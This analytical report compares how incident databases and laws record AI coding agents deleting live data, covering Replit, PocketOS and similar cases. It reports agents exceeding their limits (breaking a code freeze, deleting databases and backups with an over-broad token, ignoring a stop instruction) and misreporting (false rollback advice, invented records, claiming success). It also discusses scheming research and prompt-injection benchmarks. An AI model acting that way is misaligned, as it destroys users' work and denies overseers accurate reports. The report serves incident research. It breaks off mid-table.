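Besides its labels, the OECD's monitor generates a short explanation of why each event counts as an incident.

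The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* wrongly calls the data loss permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data through rollback. It also wrongly claims that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, although the invented people first appeared days before it. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) similarly reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, but omits that AWS restored the database about a day later.

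The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* covers both Gupta's accidental loss of a folder of test files and an unrelated security flaw that let someone run unauthorised code and secretly copy data out. Google patched the flaw. The record's harm types include "Human or fundamental rights", presumably because of the stolen data, but the monitor's explanation covers only the deletion. A count of AI incidents that harmed human rights would therefore include the deletion.

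Merging losses into one record also affects incident counts. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers several developers' losses, while AIID has separate records for Shumer and Lemos, both built from the same four news reports. Neither approach is wrong, but the OECD's would count one incident where AIID's counts two.

| Case | Monitor's account of the cause | Harm types | Task of the AI system |
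|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Malfunction and misuse | Economic/property, reputational | Content generation, interaction support |
| Gemini CLI | Malfunction | Economic/property, human or fundamental rights | Content generation |
| Antigravity | Malfunction | Economic/property | Content generation |
| Kiro | Malfunction | Economic/property | Content generation |
| OpenClaw | Malfunction | Economic/property | Goal-driven organisation |
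| DataTalks.Club | Use and malfunction | Economic/property, reputational | Content generation, interaction support |
| PocketOS | Autonomous decision | Economic/property, reputational | Content generation, goal-driven organisation |
| GPT-5.6 | Malfunction and misalignment | Economic/property | Content generation |

The explanations are sometimes more specific than the labels. Two entries in the OECD's monitor have the same harm label but different explanations. *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* describes a request to delete a folder that turned into the deletion of a whole drive, and *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ignored a safety rule.

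The monitor's task label is its closest equivalent to a marker for agents. "Goal-driven organisation" would reasonably describe all eight, but only OpenClaw and PocketOS have that label. The other six are labelled "Content generation", which would also fit a chatbot that only writes text.

The monitor also links each record to the OECD's AI principles. It links seven of the eight records to robustness and digital security. The exception is the GPT-5.6 record, although deleting a home directory by mistake is about as clear a robustness failure as any in these cases.

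The OECD classifies the Kiro outage as an incident on the grounds that it harmed critical infrastructure, but its only harm label for the outage is economic or property damage. The narrower label seems right, because the affected service shows customers what they are spending, and Amazon says the event did not affect computing, storage or databases.

### Why the mechanism disappears

News coverage is often vague about commands, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AIID's descriptions of the GPT-5.6 losses include both the wrongly expanded `$HOME` and the test settings that contained a live address. The MIT taxonomy has no code for either detail.

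These schemes have to cover every kind of AI. The MIT taxonomy's domains include discrimination, privacy, misinformation and socioeconomic harm, and a list that also named causes as specific as a wrong database address would be too long to use. One of the taxonomy's domains covers all failures of AI systems, and most accidental deletions will fall in the same part of that domain.

The OECD's monitor has a different purpose. Its explanation has to establish that an AI system was involved and that harm occurred, because those are the conditions for an incident. "Malfunction" is enough, since the classification would be the same whether the agent used the wrong path or lost an instruction. Kumar and colleagues found that AIAAIC's standard fields don't require the mechanism either.

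Automatic labelling probably makes the problem worse. A program that reads news reports can repeat their mistakes, such as the claim that the loss at Replit was permanent, and it cannot inspect a log or question the user. Automatic labelling is faster, however. The OECD's monitor dates its OpenClaw record 23 February 2026, which the AI Incident Database (AIID) gives as the day of the incident. AIID's own record, *Incident 1542* (2026), dates from 18 June.

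### What the descriptions, links and tags preserve

The later AIID record is also more informative. Yue said the agent lost her instruction to ask for approval when its harness summarised the conversation, which supports the suspicion that a full mailbox was the problem. To stop the agent, she had to use the Mac mini it was running on. AIID describes the agent as having tried to delete her emails, while the OECD reports that it deleted hundreds, so it is unclear how many she lost.

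The AI Incident Database (AIID) descriptions include the mechanism in most of these cases. *Incident 1424* mentions the outdated state file that made `terraform destroy` so damaging for DataTalks.Club. *Incident 1676*, which covers the Prisma case from July 2026, includes the mix-up of database addresses.

AIID's editors have also linked the Replit record to the Gemini CLI record, and the two GPT-5.6 records to each other, as similar incidents. These links are helpful but rare. The Antigravity, PocketOS and Kiro records have only automatic suggestions based on similar text. For PocketOS, the suggestions are an unbalanced video game, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and the cryptocurrency theft known as the DAO hack, none of which involves an agent deleting data.

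Tags are a better way to find these cases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an *AI agent systems* page that groups incidents involving agents. AIID has at least 13 records of the destructive cases discussed here: the ten in the first table, the Prisma case, the Gemini 3.5 portal case and the junctions case. The page includes 11 of the 13. The Gemini CLI and Kiro cases are missing because the editors listed only the products' names.

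Searching the titles for forms of "delete" finds nine of the 13 records. It misses Replit ("Destructive Commands"), Prisma ("Reset"), and the portal and Kiro cases, whose titles mention outages. The tag and the title search together find every record except Kiro's. The MIT codes would have found five of the ten records in the first table.

The tag covers any incident that involved an agent, including Chinese cyber espionage, ransomware, and an agent's removal of someone from a gym's waiting list. So a researcher would still have to read the descriptions to find the accidental deletions, though the tag leaves far fewer to read. Tags for particular tools, such as Terraform or Prisma, can narrow the search further if the researcher already knows which tool to look for.

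Finding records by these tags also depends on editors using the same words every time. In June 2026, the DataTalks.Club record had the tag "Agentic AI system" and only later appeared under "AI agent systems". Until then, someone searching by the more common tag would have missed it.

### Deployers and dates

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is inconsistent about whether it lists users as deployers, meaning the people or organisations that put a system to use. It lists Shumer, Davidov and Yue as deployers of agents they ran on their own computers or accounts. Gupta ran Gemini CLI in much the same way, but AIID doesn't list him as a deployer and instead lists Google and Gemini CLI itself as both developers and deployers. AIID originally didn't list Antigravity's user as a deployer either, but has since added him alongside Google.

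In a study of blame, a count by deployer would assign the Gemini CLI loss to a company and the home-directory loss to a user, even though the two men had similar control over their agents. PocketOS and Yue appear as both deployer and victim, which is probably accurate but makes simple totals hard to interpret. AIID does label all these relationships as alleged.

Recent totals will also be too low because AIID can add records months after an incident. It created its Antigravity record on 28 March 2026, 121 days after the deletion, although The Register had reported the loss in 2025. The delay for OpenClaw was 115 days. For Kiro it was about 16 weeks, but most of that was before the Financial Times made the outage public. A count of agent deletions in AIID in January 2026 would have missed Antigravity, and a count filtered by MIT code might have missed it for considerably longer.

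### The case for a general code

The best argument for using code 7.3 is that it is often correct. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the GPT-5.6 deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and made "an honest mistake", deleting the real home directory instead. If that is accurate, the model made an error and had no conflicting goal, so lack of robustness describes the deletions well.

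A more specific code can also be wrong. AIID's description of the Gemini CLI incident follows Gupta's theory, which readers on Hacker News gave good reasons to doubt. Coding the incident as "overwrote files after a failed command" would have made that theory look settled, while 7.3 would be correct under any of the proposed explanations.

The code is also consistent across all five classified records, so someone who filters by it won't miss PocketOS because of a disagreement over whether to blame the token or the model. That consistency has some value in a database covering many years and many kinds of system. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a machine that assigned 7.3 to almost every accident would be just as consistent.

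The code also leaves out the conditions Sottiaux described. The deletions mostly happened with full access enabled, no sandbox and no automatic review. Another user would need these details to avoid the same loss, and they are much less open to dispute than an agent's reasons. The Antigravity and PocketOS records have the same four codes, although a sandbox might have limited the first loss and a token with narrower permissions might have limited the second.

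## Do newer agent incident registries record the mechanism?

Newer registries record more of the mechanism than the general databases do, but some of their most useful fields are almost empty. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which Kumar and colleagues froze for analysis on 5 September 2026, has a label for failures that no attacker triggered, which separates a mistaken deletion from a prompt injection. AIR also has a field for the agent's tool access, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records.

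### What a registry record contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each record had to include a word-for-word quotation from a source they had retrieved. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

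The quotation rule stops anyone from adding an incident from memory, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't ensure that the source is correct. A record could mislead readers by accurately quoting a report that wrongly called Replit's data loss permanent.

On the website of its *Agent Incident Registry*, Enkrypt AI compares the registry's permanent record numbers to CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. The Replit incident is AIR-2025-0061. Kumar and colleagues give its harm and autonomy codes in their paper, and the other codes in this table follow from their definitions.

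| Field | What it records | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Class | How the event came to light, and whether an attacker triggered it | Safety failure |
| Realised harm | Whether a real party suffered the consequence | Yes, data loss |
| Agency | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave output that a person acted on | Agent acted |
| Autonomy | The most independent action in the event, on a four-step scale | Semi-autonomous |
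| AI type | Generative AI, other autonomous system, or not AI | Generative AI |
| Attack surface | The kind of system involved, from a list of 12 | Coding agent |
| Vector family | What set the event off, from a list of eight | Autonomous action with no adversary |
| Guardrail | Any safeguard that the source mentions | Probably the code freeze |

The agent was coded "semi-autonomous" because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, while working on a task its user had delegated. The code describes how independently the agent acted in the incident, regardless of how the product is marketed.

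These codes are much more informative than the MIT codes for the same incident, which would fit almost any accident with an AI system. But none of the fields in the table distinguishes an agent that broke a code freeze from one that misread which database it was using. PocketOS would therefore get the same codes as Replit in every row except perhaps the last. AIR also keeps a more detailed description of what triggered each event. These descriptions may include the difference, but a researcher would have to read them to count the incidents of each kind.

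### Real losses and demonstrations

AIR separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. The title of the paper AIR cites calls this a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

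The distinction has a large effect on the totals:

| Class | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (attacks and attempted attacks) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (a vulnerability reported by its finder) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. That percentage depends mostly on how many vulnerability reports the registry includes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 75 come from a single security-research site, and none of those involves realised harm. Excluding those 75 records raises the share involving realised harm from 24% to 31%.

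The autonomy codes are just as easy to misread. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This gap is poor evidence that approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 records with approval are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which seldom involve realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures for the whole catalogue so that each autonomy group had the same mix of classes, the shares became 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. That comparison is also weak, because only three records of approved actions fall outside the research classes, and the researchers draw no conclusion about whether approval works.

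The safety-failure class needs filtering before it is useful for studying deletions. The agent itself acted in 82 of the 92 records, but only 38 of those involve generative AI. The other 44 apparently involve physical systems such as self-driving cars, and a researcher can remove them using the field for AI type. The remaining 38 records, 34 of them with realised harm, still include accidents other than deletions, such as an agent publishing something without being asked.

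### Missing details and possible bias

Enkrypt AI says on its website that it codes its records for what the agent could access and whether a safeguard worked. But for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The fields for the agent's authority and whether the action was reversible are also too incomplete to analyse.

These gaps are a serious problem for records of deletions. Crane and Railway published the details of the PocketOS token, Railway's API and the backups, so a record could include them. A typical bug report on a forum contains much less detail. Marking missing details as unknown is better than guessing, but they will stay missing if nobody published them, even with a better form.

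One curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person then checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement score. They also flag 113 records in which it is debatable who or what acted. Excluding these lowers the share of records with realised harm, among those in which an agent acted, only from 33% to 32%.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products. The paper lists their affiliation as Anaconda, while the website carries Enkrypt AI's copyright and a request to contact that company before reusing the data. Their employer's commercial interest could influence which events they look for, although outsiders can check individual records through the source links. The researchers plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

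### A benchmark made entirely of attacks

Kumar and colleagues also use AIR to look for gaps in agent tests. Their example is InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, which combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks:

17 × 62 = 1,054 cases

In every case, the tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. Kumar and colleagues matched the cases to AIR's 12 kinds of system and found that 434 involved workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None involved the other nine kinds or resembled any of AIR's 92 safety failures.

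An agent could therefore ignore every injected instruction, get a perfect score, and still give Prisma the address of a live database. That is a good reason not to treat an InjecAgent score as a general safety score. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so this gap is hardly a fault. The gap isn't field-wide either, since *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* and the two benchmarks of overeager behaviour involve no attacker.

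Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the recovery options. One such test might give an agent a token with more permissions than its task requires and then make the task fail, as happened at PocketOS.

### Classifying incidents by what the user could do

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built ROGUE-AI, classify incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They started with 2,249 records from AIAAIC and 1,505 from AIID, and searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for the "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they had 695 incidents.

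In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified for inclusion. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 incidents in total. All 23 fit existing categories, so the omissions matter more for the counts than for the list of categories.

The two repositories seem to overlap very little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles and found only six in both:

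overlap = 6 / (20 + 16 − 6) = 20%

The true overlap may be larger, because the two repositories title the same event differently. AIID's title for the Replit deletion includes the word "Agent", but AIAAIC's is "AI coding assistant deletes company database", so a comparison of titles containing "agent" would miss the match. Even so, a researcher who used only one repository would probably miss many incidents.

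The taxonomy has 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. Unrequested destruction belongs under boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user asked or reaches further than the user understood. This is the largest category, with 261 incidents, but it is broad enough to include an agent that bought eggs when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted a more professional photograph.

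Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't use any of the well-known deletions to illustrate boundary violation. They use six destructive cases as examples of six other modes:

| Case | Failure mode | What the user lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Insufficient control | A reliable way to constrain the agent |
| PocketOS | No timely intervention | Time to stop the action |
| OpenClaw | Intervention or handoff failure | A stop command that worked |
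| Antigravity | No effective repair | A way to undo the deletion |
| Cowork and the family photos | Limited visibility | A view of which files the agent was removing |
| Kiro | Overextension of delegated authority | Limits on permissions that the agent inherited |

These modes are useful to product designers because each suggests a different remedy. PocketOS needed a delay before deletion, which Railway has since added, while Lemkin needed a freeze that the software enforced. The modes are less useful for finding deletions, since a search for "no timely intervention" would return PocketOS alongside a false news alert about a darts final, but might miss Replit.

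The labels are fairly reliable. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement scores for the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They coded what the sources described and didn't try to infer an agent's intentions. This avoids giving much weight to confessions, but it also means the modes seldom explain why an agent chose a destructive command.

Their definition of an agent also covers much more than coding and computer-use agents. The 695 incidents include ones involving Alexa speakers, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot, and 65% involve systems with low autonomy, meaning that a person takes part at each step. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents involve agents like Replit's.

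Wang, Zhu and colleagues want incident records to include the level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, any approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who suffered the harm. They say neither AIID nor AIAAIC records these. AIID's optional CSET scheme covers autonomy, but annotators haven't applied it to the deletions discussed here, so the complaint is fair in practice.

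### The OWASP and Microsoft lists

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10. They give the "Replit meltdown" as an example of ASI10, Rogue Agents, which they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as acting "maliciously while appearing legitimate".

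The evidence for malice or concealment in the Replit incident is weak. The agent began inventing people days before the deletion, and its false advice about rollback may have come from missing documentation. Kumar and colleagues apply ASI10 more loosely, to any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope. The incident fits that rule because the agent broke the code freeze, whatever its motive. It also fits their rule for ASI02, Tool Misuse, which covers unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's permissions.

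The PocketOS deletion happened after OWASP published the list. The best match is ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, because the agent deleted a volume with a token intended for managing domains. ASI10 also fits, since nobody had authorised the deletion. Whether ASI02 fits depends on what counts as permission, because the token allowed the deletion but Crane had never meant it to.

AIR allows several OWASP codes per record, so coders don't have to choose between the token and the agent's decision. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code. But ASI10, the code for rogue agents, also covers agents that an attacker operates, so a count of ASI10 records would mix accidents with crimes. Users can separate the two with AIR's class field. Counts from *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index that maps more than 7,000 entries to the OWASP lists, could have the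 same problem unless users also check each entry for an attacker.

Microsoft's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, published a taxonomy of agent failures in 2025. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the team worked out in advance how agents could fail, instead of starting from past incidents, and grouped the failures by their effect on safe operation. One failure mode in the taxonomy is human-in-the-loop bypass, where an action escapes human review.

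That mode fits neither Replit nor PocketOS well. Lemkin's freeze was only a chat message, and Railway's API had no confirmation step to bypass. Kiro would be a better example if the Financial Times' sources were right that its changes went ahead without the usual second approval.

### Scheming or accident?

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) classifies some similar acts under a more alarming label, "scheming-related". It identifies 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, using posts on X that contained screenshots or shared transcripts of AI conversations. Some involved coding agents that deleted files.

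They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which means the system pursues something its developers or users don't want and hides it. "Scheming-related" is a much wider term that includes a single action against the user's intentions, even if the agent did it openly. An agent that disobeyed an order not to delete a folder could therefore count as scheming-related, although nobody had shown that it schemed.

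A language model scored each post out of 9, and a post needed at least 5 to count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. That score was for posts where an innocent explanation seemed less likely, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or the post's credibility was in doubt. The researchers instructed the model to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

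That agreement doesn't show what an agent knew, because the model and the reviewers saw the same posts. The ROGUE-AI sessions suggest that many agents that destroy records and then report success never noticed the hazard, even though their transcripts look like cover-ups.

An accident is therefore the more likely explanation for most unrequested deletions. Some agents seem to notice a hazard and go ahead anyway, and calling those deletions accidents understates what the agent did. But even deliberate disobedience isn't scheming unless the agent also hides it. Good evidence of scheming would be a log showing that the agent recognised its user would object, acted anyway, and then knowingly gave a false account.

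Nothing published about PocketOS meets that standard. The agent admitted the deletion when Crane asked, and said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. The OECD summary also describes the deletion as a mistake, made after the agent misinterpreted a routine task, though the summary was generated by AI from news reports. Under Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definitions, PocketOS would be at most scheming-related, and their rule about ordinary errors might exclude it. Replit is harder to classify because the agent made false statements. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite it as a misalignment incident, a category that doesn't require concealment.

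### PocketOS under each scheme

The OECD and MIT codes below come from published records, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of "no timely intervention". The remaining codes are this report's own, based on each scheme's published definitions.

| Scheme | Code for PocketOS | What a researcher could count |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's monitor | Economic or property harm, reputational harm | AI incidents that cost somebody money or reputation |
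| MIT taxonomy in AIID | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness; unintentional | Accidental failures of any kind of AI |
| AIR | Safety failure, realised harm, agent acted, coding agent | Real harm by coding agents with no attacker involved |
| Human-agent interaction taxonomy | No timely intervention; boundary violation also fits | Failures that users had no time to stop, or in which the agent did more than they asked |
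| OWASP list | ASI03 and ASI10 | Abuse of credentials and unauthorised acts, with or without an attacker |
| *Scheming in the wild* | Misalignment without concealment, at most | Acts against users' wishes that people posted about on X |

AIR's "agent acted" code depends on Crane's account, quoted by ITPro, that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete the database, so this code is fairly well supported. None of the codes in the table records that the agent may have mistaken a live volume for part of staging. ROGUE-AI's "wrong target" label could describe that mistake, but only if the agent's explanation is true.

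AIR is the best starting point of the six for counting unrequested deletions. Its website lists filters for class, autonomy, kind of system and realised harm, but none for the type of loss. A researcher could narrow the catalogue to the 34 harmful safety failures by generative agents and read those to find the deletions, which would take a few hours.

The result would still be far too low. ROGUE-AI's catalogue lists 32 real-world data losses since January 2025, and Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 destructive operations in GitHub issues alone. Their inclusion rules differ from AIR's, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AIR misses many deletions users have reported publicly.

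## Does any rule require such incidents to be reported?

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, is the rule most likely to require a report of a deleted database, but only if the database held personal data. Laws written for AI have thresholds that an ordinary data loss rarely meets. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

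Suppose a Dutch software firm handles bookings for 40 car-rental companies. As happened at PocketOS, a coding agent finds an access token with broad permissions and deletes the live storage volume along with its backups. The bookings of 9,000 renters disappear on a Friday afternoon, and the hosting company restores them on Monday.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

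- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Dutch firm's loss injured nobody, and car-rental bookings aren't critical infrastructure. The third item is more likely to apply, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this item to infringements that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale. Most of its examples involve discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Losing a weekend of bookings probably doesn't meet that threshold, so the remaining possibility is harm to property.

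The draft guidance lists several factors for judging whether harm to property is serious, and none of them mentions data. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is hard to apply to a database that has no purchase price. Other factors include permanence, effects on people's livelihoods and knock-on effects. The Dutch bookings came back after three days, so the permanence factor would weigh against treating their loss as serious.

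The draft mentions lost records, but under critical infrastructure, where a disruption can be irreversible if essential records such as patient data or financial transactions are lost and nobody can reliably restore them. The drafters may not have thought of data as property, or may not have considered the question. The list of factors isn't clearly exhaustive, so a company could still argue that an unrecoverable database counts.

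The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors". An agent's developer could therefore argue, as Amazon did over Kiro, that the user's permissions caused the incident. Whether the developer had to report it would then depend on how that dispute was resolved.

### Who has to report under the AI Act

Article 73 places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put such systems on the market under their own names. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* confirms that the duty applies to no one else. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product regulated for safety or because its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law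 enforcement. A general coding agent used on a booking system is not high-risk on either ground.

The 2026 amendments also postponed most high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, only that chapter's first three sections. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in Chapter III, so Article 73 probably covers almost nothing until that test applies.

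Article 55 is more relevant because it applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. In the Dutch case, the duty would fall on the company that made the agent's underlying model. It wouldn't fall on the software firm, or on the maker of the coding tool unless the toolmaker had also developed such a model.

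A report under Article 55 would be useful to anyone studying how agents destroy data. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's template, under which a report includes the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, its inputs, and any safeguards that failed. For PocketOS, this would include the part of the session that Crane didn't publish. The deadline for reporting serious harm to property is 15 days, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

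These details come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must also monitor media reports and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report incidents. A developer could therefore learn of a deletion from a user's post, but it would have to report the deletion to the AI Office only if it judged the deletion serious.

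### How developers have interpreted "serious"

OpenAI's handling of incidents involving its agents suggests that developers interpret "serious" narrowly. OpenAI reported the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report when independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

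In the remaining case, thousands of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, and presents the report as one about the wiki case. Euractiv wrote nine days later that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesman doesn't name the incident in the quoted remarks, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

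Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the wiki to 3,103 agents over about seven weeks. If OpenAI didn't consider that reportable, a model developer is unlikely to report one firm's missing bookings. But OpenAI may have had a different reason for not reporting. The Act exempts research and testing on systems before their release, except for testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts testing beyond the Act. The exemption wouldn't help a developer in the Dutch case, where a paying customer was using a released product.

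It is also uncertain whether incidents other than data loss must be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It recognises four kinds:

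- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

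Only the second could cover a loss of data without any injury. But a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's definition of property includes intangible property, so a database might qualify, but a $1 million loss would be a thousandth of the threshold. The Replit agent's false advice about rollback wouldn't count as deception under this law either, because the agent misled its user, not the model's developer.

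New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The quoted wording describes the PocketOS deletion almost exactly. Amendments in 2026 largely replaced the 2025 definitions with California's. The Dutch firm's loss, or a similar one in New York, would fall far below the threshold in either version.

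### The GDPR's broader definition

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or disclosure of personal data. A breach of security does not require an attacker, because the GDPR's security principle includes protection against accidental loss. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, therefore treats accidental deletion as a breach. The definition sets no minimum value for the data.

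Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its national authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Where feasible, it must do so within 72 hours of learning of the breach. In the Dutch case, the rental companies are responsible for the data, since the software firm only handles it for them. The firm must tell the companies about the breach without undue delay, and each company must then decide whether to notify the authority.

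If the firm had restored the bookings within an hour, most of the companies could reasonably have decided not to notify. But some renters arrived on Saturday and nobody had a record of their booking, so the companies should probably notify, although they could argue that a ruined weekend is only an inconvenience. If they heard about the loss on Friday at 4 p.m., they would have until Monday at 4 p.m. to notify.

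The notification must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken in response, and name a contact. Where possible, it should also give approximate numbers of people and records. A typical company among the 40, with 225 affected renters, could meet these requirements by writing:

> Our booking supplier accidentally lost a database containing the names, contact details and bookings of about 225 customers. Some could not collect their cars. The supplier restored the data on Monday and now stores its backups separately. You can contact our data protection officer with any questions.

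This notification is truthful and contains everything on that list, but it doesn't mention an agent. The rental company might not know that one was involved. An authority may ask further questions, and a national form can include a question about causes, but Article 33 doesn't require anyone to state that software took an action nobody requested.

The organisation must also keep an internal record of the facts of every breach, including those it doesn't report. The Board's guidelines recommend that this record include the causes. The best account of an agent's deletion might therefore be in a company's files, which the authority can inspect but the public can't.

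The GDPR also leaves out some losses that agents cause. It doesn't apply to purely personal use, so Davidov had no duty to report his family's missing photos. A company that loses source code containing no personal data doesn't have to report the loss either. Notifications may also become rarer, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to require them only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The proposal would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. White & Case noted in mid-2026 that these changes were still under negotiation.

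Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, counts an event that compromises the availability of stored data as an incident. Only organisations in certain sectors, mostly medium-sized or larger, have to report incidents, and only significant ones. Their final report must give the likely root cause. The Dutch firm may be too small to be covered. Its hosting company probably would be covered, but one customer's deleted volume is unlikely to count as a severe disruption of the hosting service.

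### The OECD's voluntary framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that governments and other organisations can use to collect comparable records of AI incidents. No one is legally obliged to use it, though seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory for reports made under the framework. The criteria are grouped under eight headings: incident metadata, harm details, people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, task and output, and other information. No heading covers the cause, but whoever files the report could explain it in the written description.

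The OECD's definition of an incident is easier to meet than the AI Act's. As the European Commission quotes it, any harm to property is enough for an AI incident, and only a "serious AI incident" requires serious harm. The Dutch firm's loss would therefore probably qualify as an AI incident. The Commission wants its reporting to match the OECD's approach (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). But the Act's duty covers only serious incidents, so reports under it would leave out most deletions even if the forms matched closely.

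| Rule | Who would report the Dutch loss | Does the loss qualify? | Does the report have to explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Nobody; the agent isn't a high-risk system | No | Not applicable |
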